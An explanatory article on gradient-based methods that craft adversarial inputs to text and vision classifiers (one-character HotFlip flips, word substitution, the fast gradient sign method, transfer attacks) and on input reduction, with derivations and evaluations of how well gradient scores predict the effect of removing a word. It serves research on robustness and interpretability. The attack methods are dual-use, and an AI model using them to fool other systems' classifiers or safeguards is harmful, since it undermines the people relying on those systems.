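# Gradient-based methods for generating adversarial and reduced inputs to text and vision models

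## Inputs, gradients and the two kinds of altered input

A neural network that sorts news stories by subject, or names the object in a photograph, turns numbers representing the input into a probability for each possible label. Each step of the calculation is differentiable, or nearly so, which means calculus can give the slope of any output with respect to any input number. These slopes make up the input gradient, which estimates how much each word or pixel matters to a prediction. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for the whole input.

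Researchers use the estimate in two ways. Some look for the small edit that should most harm the model's prediction, to produce an adversarial input, which a person would label as before but the model gets wrong. Others repeatedly delete parts that seem not to matter until they have a reduced input, which is a fragment, often one or two words long, for which the model still makes its original prediction.

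### From words and pixels to probabilities

A text model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It first represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's place and 0 everywhere else. One-hot vectors don't encode meaning ("good" is as far from "terrific" as it is from "Tuesday"), so the model multiplies each one by a table of learned numbers, which in effect looks up one row of the table. That row is the token's embedding, a much shorter vector, and the rest of the network works only with embeddings.

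*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses a typical small classifier for film reviews. Its dictionary holds 10,000 words and one entry for all others. Each word becomes an integer and then an embedding of 128 numbers, so the network receives a 71-word review as a table of 71 rows and 128 columns. The network processes the rows in order, carrying a state from one to the next, then averages the results and gives probabilities for "positive" and "negative".

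An image model doesn't need the lookup because its input is already numerical, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. Cameras and file formats often store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, and researchers commonly rescale the values to between 0 and 1. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset for testing image classifiers, is a list of 784 such numbers.

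Text and image classifiers end alike. The last layer produces a raw score $S_c$ for every label $c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

The model's prediction is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities always sum to 1, so unless the designers add a label for "none of these", the model has to assign one of its usual labels even to a blank page or a burst of static. Nothing in the formula keeps the confidence low for such inputs.

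### The gradient with respect to the input

The notation needed is short:

$$\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_n), \qquad f(y \mid \mathbf{x}), \qquad J(\mathbf{x}, y) = -\log f(y \mid \mathbf{x}), \qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an input of $n$ tokens, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of token $x_i$. The model gives label $y$ the probability $f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$. The loss $J$ measures how badly the model does when $y$ is the right answer. It is 0 when the model gives $y$ a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The last expression is the input gradient at token $i$, a vector with one slope for each number in the embedding. For an image, $x_i$ is a pixel value, and the gradient is taken directly with respect to that value.

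A forward pass runs the model from input to output. A backward pass starts from the output or the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer in reverse. Training repeats these two passes many times to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, the model's learned numbers, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. To compute the input gradient, the weights stay fixed and the backward pass continues to the input. Someone building an adversarial input does roughly the reverse of training, changing the input instead of the weights to increase the loss.

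It makes little difference whether one differentiates the probability or the loss, because $\nabla J = -\nabla f / f$, so the two gradients for a given label point in opposite directions. The gradient of the raw score can point in a different direction, because a label's probability also depends on the scores of the other labels and can rise just because those scores fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred raw scores for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, when they searched for the image that best represents a class.

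Their paper also gives the usual argument for reading a gradient as importance. Suppose the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels. Then the size of each weight would rank the pixels. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that sum are the gradient:

$$f(y \mid \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) \approx f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$$

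This first-order approximation treats the model as linear around the current input, so it is accurate for a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ but may not be for a large one, such as removing a whole word.

An early experiment on text shows how the approximation can mislead. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used the size of the gradient at each embedding to measure salience. A simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradient put all the weight on the second clause and none on "I hate the movie". When given only the second clause, the network confidently classified it as positive. The network must therefore have relied on the first clause to classify the full sentence, even though the gradient didn't show this.

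### A small change and a large deletion

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of adversarial inputs to a text classifier that differ from the original by one character. The classifier reads news items character by character and labels them World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. One item reports that the South African township of Soweto is marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", and the classifier labels it World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changes the label to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. The classifier is initially more confident about a second item, on Gordon Brown and the Labour Party, which it labels World with 75% confidence. One wrong letter in "opposition" changes that label to Business, with 94% confidence.

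Such an input is adversarial if the model's prediction changes but the correct label stays the same, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021). Without the second condition, the changed prediction could be correct: if someone rewrites a story about Soweto into one about semiconductors, Sci/Tech is the right answer.

A reduced input comes from the opposite procedure. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, worked with a model that answers questions about a passage of text. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. They then repeatedly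 removed the least important word of the question, as estimated from the gradient, for as long as the answer stayed the same. In the end only the word "did" remained, and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

The passage stayed intact, so the model was not answering from the word "did" alone. But a person who sees only "did" in place of the full question cannot know what is being asked, and should become less confident. This failure is insensitivity to changes in the input, whereas the Soweto example shows a model that is far too sensitive to them.

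Reduced inputs resemble "rubbish class" examples, the name Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to inputs that a person would put in none of the categories. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above one half. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the mistakes. Feng and colleagues argue that input reduction turns a valid example into this kind of rubbish one word at a time. The comparison seems fair, except that a reduced question keeps words from a real question, while the noise was never meaningful.

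### Why text is harder to edit than an image

A pixel's brightness can change by a small amount. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs until a well-known image classifier labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels, and most people would see no difference.

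One can swap, remove or keep a token, but not change it slightly. The lookup from a token's integer to its embedding is not differentiable, so the gradient reaches the embedding but not the token. An attacker can move an embedding slightly along the gradient, but the result will almost never be the embedding of an actual word. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that earlier work that added noise to embeddings did not produce actual text.

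Papernot and colleagues got around this by searching the dictionary. Their algorithm picks a position in the review and replaces the word there with the one whose embedding differs from it most nearly in the direction indicated by the gradient. It repeats this until the prediction flips. This worked on all 2,000 training reviews and changed an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, or about 13% of the text. That is a much larger change than two brightness levels. The classifier had also fitted those reviews perfectly but scored only 78.21% on new ones, so the result is weak evidence about reviews it had not memorised. The algorithm also doesn't check whether the review keeps its meaning.

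A more serious problem is that replacing a word can change the meaning of the text. If "good" is replaced with "bad" in "this was a good movie", the model should change its prediction, so the change isn't evidence of a flaw. Misspellings such as "mooP" for "mood" largely avoid this problem because readers easily recognize the intended word.

Deletion partly reverses the comparison, because removing a word leaves a shorter sentence that most text models will accept, while a pixel removed from a photograph has to be replaced with something. Deletion can also be used either to attack a model or to explain its decisions. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's prediction. Like an adversarial attack, their method looks for a minimal change, but they used it to explain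 decisions, and they note that it differs from adversarial examples in being discrete.

### White-box access

To compute a gradient one needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients and not only to its outputs. Someone with black-box access can send in inputs and read off the predictions. That is enough to delete a word and see what happens, one forward pass at a time, but it rules out the backward pass. (The survey by Madsen and colleagues cuts this more finely, and separates methods that need only a gradient from those that need to know every weight and operation.)

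An attacker who can't see a model's weights can still build adversarial inputs on another network and try them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with small digit classifiers. They altered images to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, and a second network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors in the second network. Most of the altered images failed to transfer, but a fifth is a lot for an attacker without access to the target's weights.

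### Where the methods come from

Researchers used input gradients to explain predictions before the recent wave of deep learning. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) criticized existing methods for ranking features over a whole dataset without explaining individual predictions. They proposed explaining each prediction with the gradient of the class probability at that data point. On a classic dataset of iris measurements, this showed that two species differ from a third for opposite reasons, one because its petals are smaller and the other because they are larger, which a global ranking would obscure. They also noted that the gradient is zero where the probability is flat and so explains nothing there, a limitation the method still has. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks and computed a map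 of important pixels in one backward pass.

Adversarial images date from the same month. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and found one for every image and every network they tried. *HotFlip* traces attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004, so the new elements were the neural networks and the tiny size of the changes. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses essentially the same one and credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation.

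The reason such inputs exist is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to linearity. If each of $n$ pixels moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, a weighted sum of the pixels shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With enough pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large effect. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea by moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of the loss gradient. The attack works well, but that does not show the explanation is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. If so, the first-order approximation finds damaging edits even where its assumption of linearity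 fails.

Gradient methods took a few years to move to text. Li and colleagues applied gradients to word embeddings in 2015, and Papernot's group attacked its own review classifier in 2016. In 2017, *HotFlip* reduced the computation needed to choose an edit by estimating the best single swap with one forward and one backward pass. In 2018, Feng and colleagues took the word rankings used to explain predictions and tested how a prediction changes when the lowest-ranked words are removed. To rank the words, they needed a score for each one that estimates the effect of removing it.

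## How a gradient scores a token for removal

The most direct way to find out how much a word matters to a prediction is to take it out and run the model again. If a model predicts label $y$ for an input $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the same input without token $x_i$, then the leave-one-out importance of that token is the confidence the model loses:

$$g_i = f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

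A positive value means that the token supported the prediction, and a negative value means that the model is more confident without it. Language models write a response instead of choosing a label, so *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) replaces the confidence with the log-probability of the whole response and keeps the rest of the definition.

Scoring $n$ tokens by removing each one in turn takes $n$ forward passes, plus one for the full input. This takes little compute for a ten-word question, but a 5,000-token document needs 5,001 passes. Deleting the whole document one token at a time and rescoring the remaining tokens after each deletion would take about 12.5 million. Gradient times input estimates all $n$ scores from one forward pass and one backward pass.

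### The derivation

To use the first-order approximation here, one has to describe the removal of a token as a change in numbers, and the usual choice is to move the token's embedding to the zero vector. The change is then $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{0} - \mathbf{e}_i = -\mathbf{e}_i$, while every other embedding stays where it is. Putting this into the approximation gives

$$f(y \mid \mathbf{x} \text{ with } \mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{0}) \approx f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$$

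Subtracting both sides from $f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ leaves the confidence lost on the left and the estimate of it on the right:

$$g_i \approx \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_k e_{ik} \, \frac{\partial f(y \mid \mathbf{x})}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

A token's score is calculated by multiplying each number in its embedding by the slope at that number and adding up the products. The backward pass gives the slopes for every token at once, so scoring each further token requires only one short dot product. Feng and colleagues used this score in all their experiments.

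The same derivation works when a token with embedding $\mathbf{r}$ replaces $x_i$, and gives the score $(\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{r}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f$. Using a mask token's embedding instead of the zero vector therefore changes the scores, and possibly their order, even though the gradient is the same.

### What the estimate assumes

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, write that gradient scores assume the function is close to linear around the input and that all other features stay fixed while one is examined. They think that probably neither assumption holds in most cases, but that gradient-based attacks usually succeed anyway. An attacker can tolerate poor estimates because, unlike someone who reads the scores as an explanation, they can check each edit with one more forward pass, and they need only one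 edit to work.

The linear approximation is a strong assumption for a removal, because the step is long. In *GlitchMiner*, a method for finding tokens that make language models misbehave, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute the errors of similar estimates to candidate tokens whose embeddings lie far from the starting point, so they restrict each step of their search to the 32 nearest neighbours. A removal can't be restricted this way, because the distance to zero is always the full length of the embedding.

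Each score describes the effect of removing one token while all the others stay fixed. Adding two scores gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing both tokens, but the sum leaves out any interaction between them. For example, in "not bad", the effect of "bad" on a film review classifier should depend heavily on whether "not" is still there.

The zero vector is also a poor stand-in for deletion. Deleting a token shortens the sequence and moves every later token up one place. A token with a zero embedding keeps its place, and in a transformer the other tokens can still attend to it. Zero is usually not the embedding of any real word, so the model has not been trained on such an input.

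Transformers such as BERT add a vector for the token's position to its word embedding. The gradient is the same with respect to the word embedding and the sum, but its dot product with each is different. The dot product with the sum estimates the effect of erasing the position as well as the word.

Comparing a gradient score with the effect of actually deleting the token therefore mixes two errors. The first is the difference between the linear estimate and the true effect of setting the embedding to zero, and the second is the difference between the effects of zeroing the embedding and deleting the token. Because of the second error, the score can match deletion poorly even when the model is nearly linear.

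### Choices that change the ranking

Papers that rank tokens "by gradient" use different scores. *AdapLeR* (Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar, 2022) presents a method that speeds up BERT by dropping tokens between layers. The paper distinguishes the norm of the gradient, which it calls sensitivity, from gradient times input. The norm measures how steeply the output changes around the embedding but does not account for where the embedding is. AdapLeR's own score multiplies the embedding and the gradient element by element, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products instead of their sum.

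These scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.5, −1). The products are 1 and −1, so the dot product is 0. The score from *AdapLeR* is 1.41 and the gradient norm is 1.12. Only the dot product estimates the effect of moving the embedding to zero, so the estimated effect of removing this token is zero.

The order of removal also depends on whether tokens are ranked by signed score or by absolute value. If three tokens have dot products of −0.4, 0.05 and 0.6, removing the lowest signed score first deletes the −0.4 token, which seems to be evidence against the prediction. Ranking by absolute value deletes the 0.05 token first and keeps the −0.4 token longer. Signed scores suit a search for the shortest input that keeps a label, because removing evidence against the label tends to raise confidence. Absolute values are useful for finding which tokens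 affect the output at all.

The ranking also depends on which output one differentiates. The probability and the loss give the same ranking once the sign is flipped, but the raw score, or logit, can give a different one. If a word adds 2 to the logit for "positive" and 3 to the logit for "negative", its logit-based importance for "positive" is +2, but removing it would make "positive" more probable because the logit for "negative" would fall further. Feng and colleagues differentiated the probability, while Modarressi and colleagues differentiated the logit.

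Many models split long words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score. Adding the pieces' dot products matches the derivation, because the sum is the first-order estimate for moving all the pieces to zero together. Averaging them instead can change how words rank. If a word has three pieces that score 0.3 each, it gets 0.9 from the sum and 0.3 from the average, so it ranks above an unsplit word with a score of 0.5 when the scores are summed but below it when they are averaged.

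### Saturation and redundancy

A two-word model shows how badly the estimate can fail. Let the numbers $a$ and $b$ stand for the embeddings of two words, both equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. The model computes

$$z = 2\tanh(3a) + 0.5\,b$$

and predicts "positive" when $z$ is above 0, with confidence $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The function tanh is 0 at 0, rises steeply, and levels off just below 1. With both words present, $z$ is 2.49 and the confidence is 0.92. The slopes at that point are

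$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a} = 6\,(1 - \tanh^2 3) \approx 0.06, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial b} = 0.5$$

Because $a$ and $b$ are both 1, these slopes are also the gradient-times-input scores.

| Word | Gradient times input | True drop in $z$ when removed | Confidence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.06 | 1.99 | 0.62 |
| $b$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Deleting the lowest-scored word removes $a$, which carries about 80% of the evidence. The label stays positive because $z$ is still 0.5, so checking only the label would not reveal the mistake.

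The cause is saturation. Word $a$ has pushed tanh onto its flat part, where a small change in $a$ barely changes the output, but removing $a$ entirely takes the function back down the steep part. Making the function respond more strongly to $a$ can even lower the word's score. If the 3 in the formula were a 1, the estimate for $a$ would be 0.84 and the true drop 1.52. With a 5, the estimate would be 0.002 and the true drop 2.00. Differentiating the confidence instead of $z$ doesn't help, because it multiplies both scores by about 0.07 and so doesn't change their order. Saturation may also explain why the gradient gave a low score to the clause that decided the label in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", although that experiment did not isolate the cause. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from zero to the input, was designed to address this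 failure.

Redundancy is harder to fix. Suppose two words carry the same evidence and the model computes $z = 2\tanh(3(a + b))$. With both present, $z$ is almost exactly 2. Gradient times input gives each word about 0.0001, and leave-one-out gives each about 0.01, because either word alone keeps $z$ close to 2. Removing both takes $z$ to 0 and the confidence from 0.88 to 0.50. The gradient and the true effect of removing one word agree fairly well here, but neither shows that the pair decides the prediction.

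The difference appears after one of the two words is deleted. Leave-one-out then gives the remaining word a score of 1.99, while gradient times input gives it 0.06. Recomputing the scores after each deletion is therefore enough to keep the last copy from being deleted with leave-one-out, but not with gradient times input.

The estimate can also be too high. If $z = 2\max(a, b)$, with $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, the gradient gives an estimate of 2.2 for $a$, but removing $a$ lowers $z$ by only 0.2 because $b$ is then the maximum.

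### What layer normalisation and attention do

Some parts of real transformers behave like these small examples. One is layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so that later layers receive numbers on a steady scale. It turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), so doubling or halving the list has no effect. Gradient times input measures the slope of the output as the vector shrinks towards zero, so it can be close to zero across a LayerNorm even when the LayerNorm's output matters a lot.

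Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove this for the total score. If $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the activations and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $R$ is gradient times input, $x$ goes into the LayerNorm and $y$ comes out. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total survives. Individual scores can still be large if they have opposite signs, and many transformers carry part of the signal around their LayerNorms, so the result does not mean that every token ends up with a score of zero.

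Attention distorts the total in a different way. An attention head computes a weighted average of the token vectors, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, where the weight $p_{ij}$ depends on how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match. A token therefore affects the result both by adding to the average and by changing the weights. The gradient combines these two effects. Ali and colleagues show that, as a result, the totals entering and leaving the head differ whenever the matching scores and the token vectors vary together, as they probably will. Some heads then get too much influence on the final scores and others too little.

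They treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. They tested this on short film reviews by replacing every token with an "unknown word" token, then restoring the original tokens in order of score, highest first. They plotted the correct label's probability as tokens were restored and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when the probability recovers sooner. Random order scored 0.664 and plain gradient times input scored 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, holding only the LayerNorm divisor constant gave 0.907, and holding both constant gave 0.908. Nearly all the improvement came from the LayerNorm change, and on a second set of reviews the attention change alone made the result slightly worse.

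This supports their diagnosis, but only indirectly for removal, because the test restores tokens cumulatively and does not compare each score with the effect of removing that one token. In their theory, they also judge scores by whether the scores add up to the model's output, which leave-one-out scores need not do. In the redundancy example above, the two leave-one-out scores add up to about 0.02 when $z$ is 2.

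*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares versions of the small language model GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm, and reports that first-order estimates were no more accurate without it. This appears to conflict with the argument of Ali and colleagues, but those estimates are for replacing one ordinary internal activation with another, while Ali and colleagues' argument is about shrinking a vector to zero. Both findings could be right if LayerNorm harms estimates of removal more than estimates of replacement, but neither paper tests that.

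Attention weights saturate because they come from a softmax. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its matching score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, this is a rise of 6.9, which would bring the weight to about 0.5. A first-order estimate predicts that the weight would rise by only 0.007, because it uses the slope at the starting point, $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$.

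Redundancy also occurs inside attention. The weights in a head sum to 1, so when one token loses weight, the others gain it. If the others carry similar information, the head's output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and reports that it makes gradients vanish for influential attention scores and leads to underestimates of their importance.

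### How well gradients and real removals agree

Feng and colleagues make the strongest claim for the approximation, that it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search, and give this as their reason for using it throughout. If so, saturation must rarely have hidden an important word in their experiments, because the gradient would have ranked that word at the bottom and the exhaustive search would not.

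It would be unwise to extend the claim much beyond the three models it covers, one each for reading comprehension, natural language inference, and visual question answering. None of them is a transformer. The words considered for removal came from questions and single sentences, not long documents. Choosing the same least important word at each step also does not show that the rest of the ranking, or the size of any score, was right.

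For large language models, the nearest test is in *AttriBoT*. Liu and colleagues computed true leave-one-out scores for sentences or paragraphs in the context given to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then checked how well methods that need less compute found the few passages that mattered most. One of these methods was the norm of the gradient over each passage. On all three question-answering datasets, the paper's own approximations, based on forward passes, gave a better trade-off between compute and agreement with the true scores than the alternatives. This is only weak evidence against gradient times input, because the test used the gradient's norm instead of the dot product in the derivation, and a passage is much larger than a word.

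Research on the internal components of transformers gives more precise figures. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, replace the activation of a single component with its value from another input, and measure the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change as $\nabla_a M \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $M$ is the output measure, $a$ is the activation and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between the two values. This is the gradient-times-input formula with an internal activation in place of an embedding and the value from another input in place of zero. Comparing the estimate with the measured change tests the linear approximation without requiring a choice of what replaces a deleted word.

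*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates of components' effects with the true effects in language models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error, as a share of the full range of effects, ran from 7% for one model on a number-comparison task to 69% for another on factual recall. The estimates were better at ranking components than at measuring the size of their effects. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was between 0.35 and 0.72, which corresponds to about 68% and 86% of all pairs in the right order. The best ranking came from a case where the error in size was 52%. This is encouraging for deletion, which needs only the order, but some components were seriously misplaced. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was less than a quarter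 of its true effect.

They also looked for the source of the errors. The exact effect differs from the estimate by

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top} H \boldsymbol{\delta} + \Phi(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves, and $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. A natural guess is that most of the curvature comes from the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and had almost no correlation with the local kind. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%. The trouble lies in everything downstream, and a word's embedding has the entire network downstream of it, so there is little reason to expect smaller errors for words.

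The same analysis provides a check on the first-order estimate, the ratio of the second-order term's size to that estimate. A high ratio warns that the estimate may be wrong. On one model, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In the two-word example, the ratio is 0 for $b$ and about 3 for $a$, so the check would correctly flag $a$. But adding the second-order term would raise the score of $a$ only from 0.06 to 0.24, still below the 0.50 for $b$, because the curvature is also small on the flat part of tanh.

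How closely gradient estimates match measured effects also depends on the model and its task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and true patching effects in models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, the latter indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the input, the estimate for π0.5 had the wrong sign. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a similar difference between tasks in small transformers with 20 components. The rank correlation between a component's gradient and the effect of disabling it averaged 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, and it was negative in one sorting training run. The pattern was the same whether a component was set to zero or to its average, so the choice of replacement does not explain the lower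 correlation on sorting.

More careful gradient methods still predict the effect of a removal imperfectly. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a module to edit a language model's internal activations at every token, to imitate the effect of adding a suggestion to the prompt or removing it. They scored each edit with integrated gradients, then switched edits off one at a time to measure their true effects. The median rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.58 in a Gemma model and 0.68 in a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when the edits were ranked by size alone. Each correlation covers only ten positions, five of them chosen for their high scores, which probably makes agreement look better than it would over a whole text.

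Because these results are so uneven, good agreement between gradient scores and true leave-one-out scores in one model doesn't guarantee good agreement in another. Measuring agreement takes little compute on short inputs. True leave-one-out scores for thirty sentences of fifteen words take 480 forward passes, and comparing them with the gradient scores shows whether a model's agreement is closer to that of GR00T N1.7 or π0.5.

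## Removing words until the prediction changes

If the words at the bottom of a ranking don't matter, a model should make the same prediction without them, and the words that survive repeated deletion should be the ones it needs. Input reduction, which Feng and colleagues introduced, tests this in four steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its prediction.
2. Score every word by gradient times input, using the probability of that prediction.
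3. Delete the lowest-scored word and run the model on what is left.
4. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 2 with the shorter input. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

Input reduction preserves the model's original prediction, right or wrong, so it doesn't need the correct answer, and the model's accuracy is the same on the reduced inputs as on the originals. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass, and a ten-word question needs at most ten rounds.

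Step 4 stops at the first failure, even if the model could have done without some other word. To find shorter remainders, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which works on several partly reduced versions of the input at once. From each version it can delete any of the $k$ lowest-scored words instead of only the lowest. When $L$ words are left, the width of the beam is

$$\max(1, \min(k, L - 3))$$

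The search uses a beam size of $k = 5$ because larger beams gave comparable results. It considers five deletions for an eight-word question, two for a five-word question, and one for a question of four words or fewer.

### Three tasks, and one or two words left

Feng and colleagues ran the search on three tasks. SQuAD consists of questions about paragraphs of text, and the DrQA Document Reader predicts the first and last words of the answer in the paragraph. SNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the BiMPM model predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. VQA consists of questions about photographs, and for this task they used the model Show, Ask, Attend and Answer. They removed words only from the questions and hypotheses.

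The requirement that the prediction stay the same is much stricter on SQuAD than on SNLI. An SNLI model chooses among three labels, so a fragment will sometimes keep its label by chance. A SQuAD model has to pick out exactly the same span of words as before, and a 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 possible spans.

The average reduced input had 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SNLI premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model correctly labelled the pair a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the model gave the same label with a confidence of 0.706, although the premise, if anything, entails "dancing".

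### The "Broncos" question

The order of deletions shows where a question stops making sense. In one SQuAD passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model's answer is "Stanford University" at every step below. The two confidence values are for the first and last words of that answer.

| Question | Confidence | Deleted next |
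|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

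Deleting "Broncos", the first word removed, makes it impossible to tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changes. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out would not highlight "Broncos" either, and that this is a failure of the model, not the method. The word's low score is accurate because the model can make its prediction without it.

The passage's wording may explain this. It says that the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford but that the Panthers "used" a facility, so "Where did" and "practice" may be enough to match the Broncos' sentence. If so, the model relies on a cue that works for this passage but would fail on one that used the same verb for both teams.

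Unlike the earlier deletions, removing "Where" cuts the confidence roughly in half, but "Stanford University" is still the model's first choice, so the shorter question passes the check. A rule that also required high confidence would have stopped one step earlier, at "Where did practice Super?", which is no easier to answer.

### What people could do with the fragments

To test whether the reduced inputs make sense to people, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another did it with the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw an original input and said which of two shortened versions they preferred, one made by input reduction and the other by deleting the same number of words at random. The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct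 answers, and the other figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The model's accuracy is 100% on both the original and reduced inputs, because the experiment used only examples the model predicted correctly and input reduction preserves its predictions. The workers were far less accurate on the reduced inputs than on the originals for SQuAD, VQA and the entailment pairs. Their preferences between the reduced inputs and inputs with words removed at random were close to even, which Feng and colleagues take to mean that the reduced inputs look almost random to people. This interpretation is fair for SQuAD and most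 of SNLI, but on VQA the workers preferred the reduced question about three times in five.

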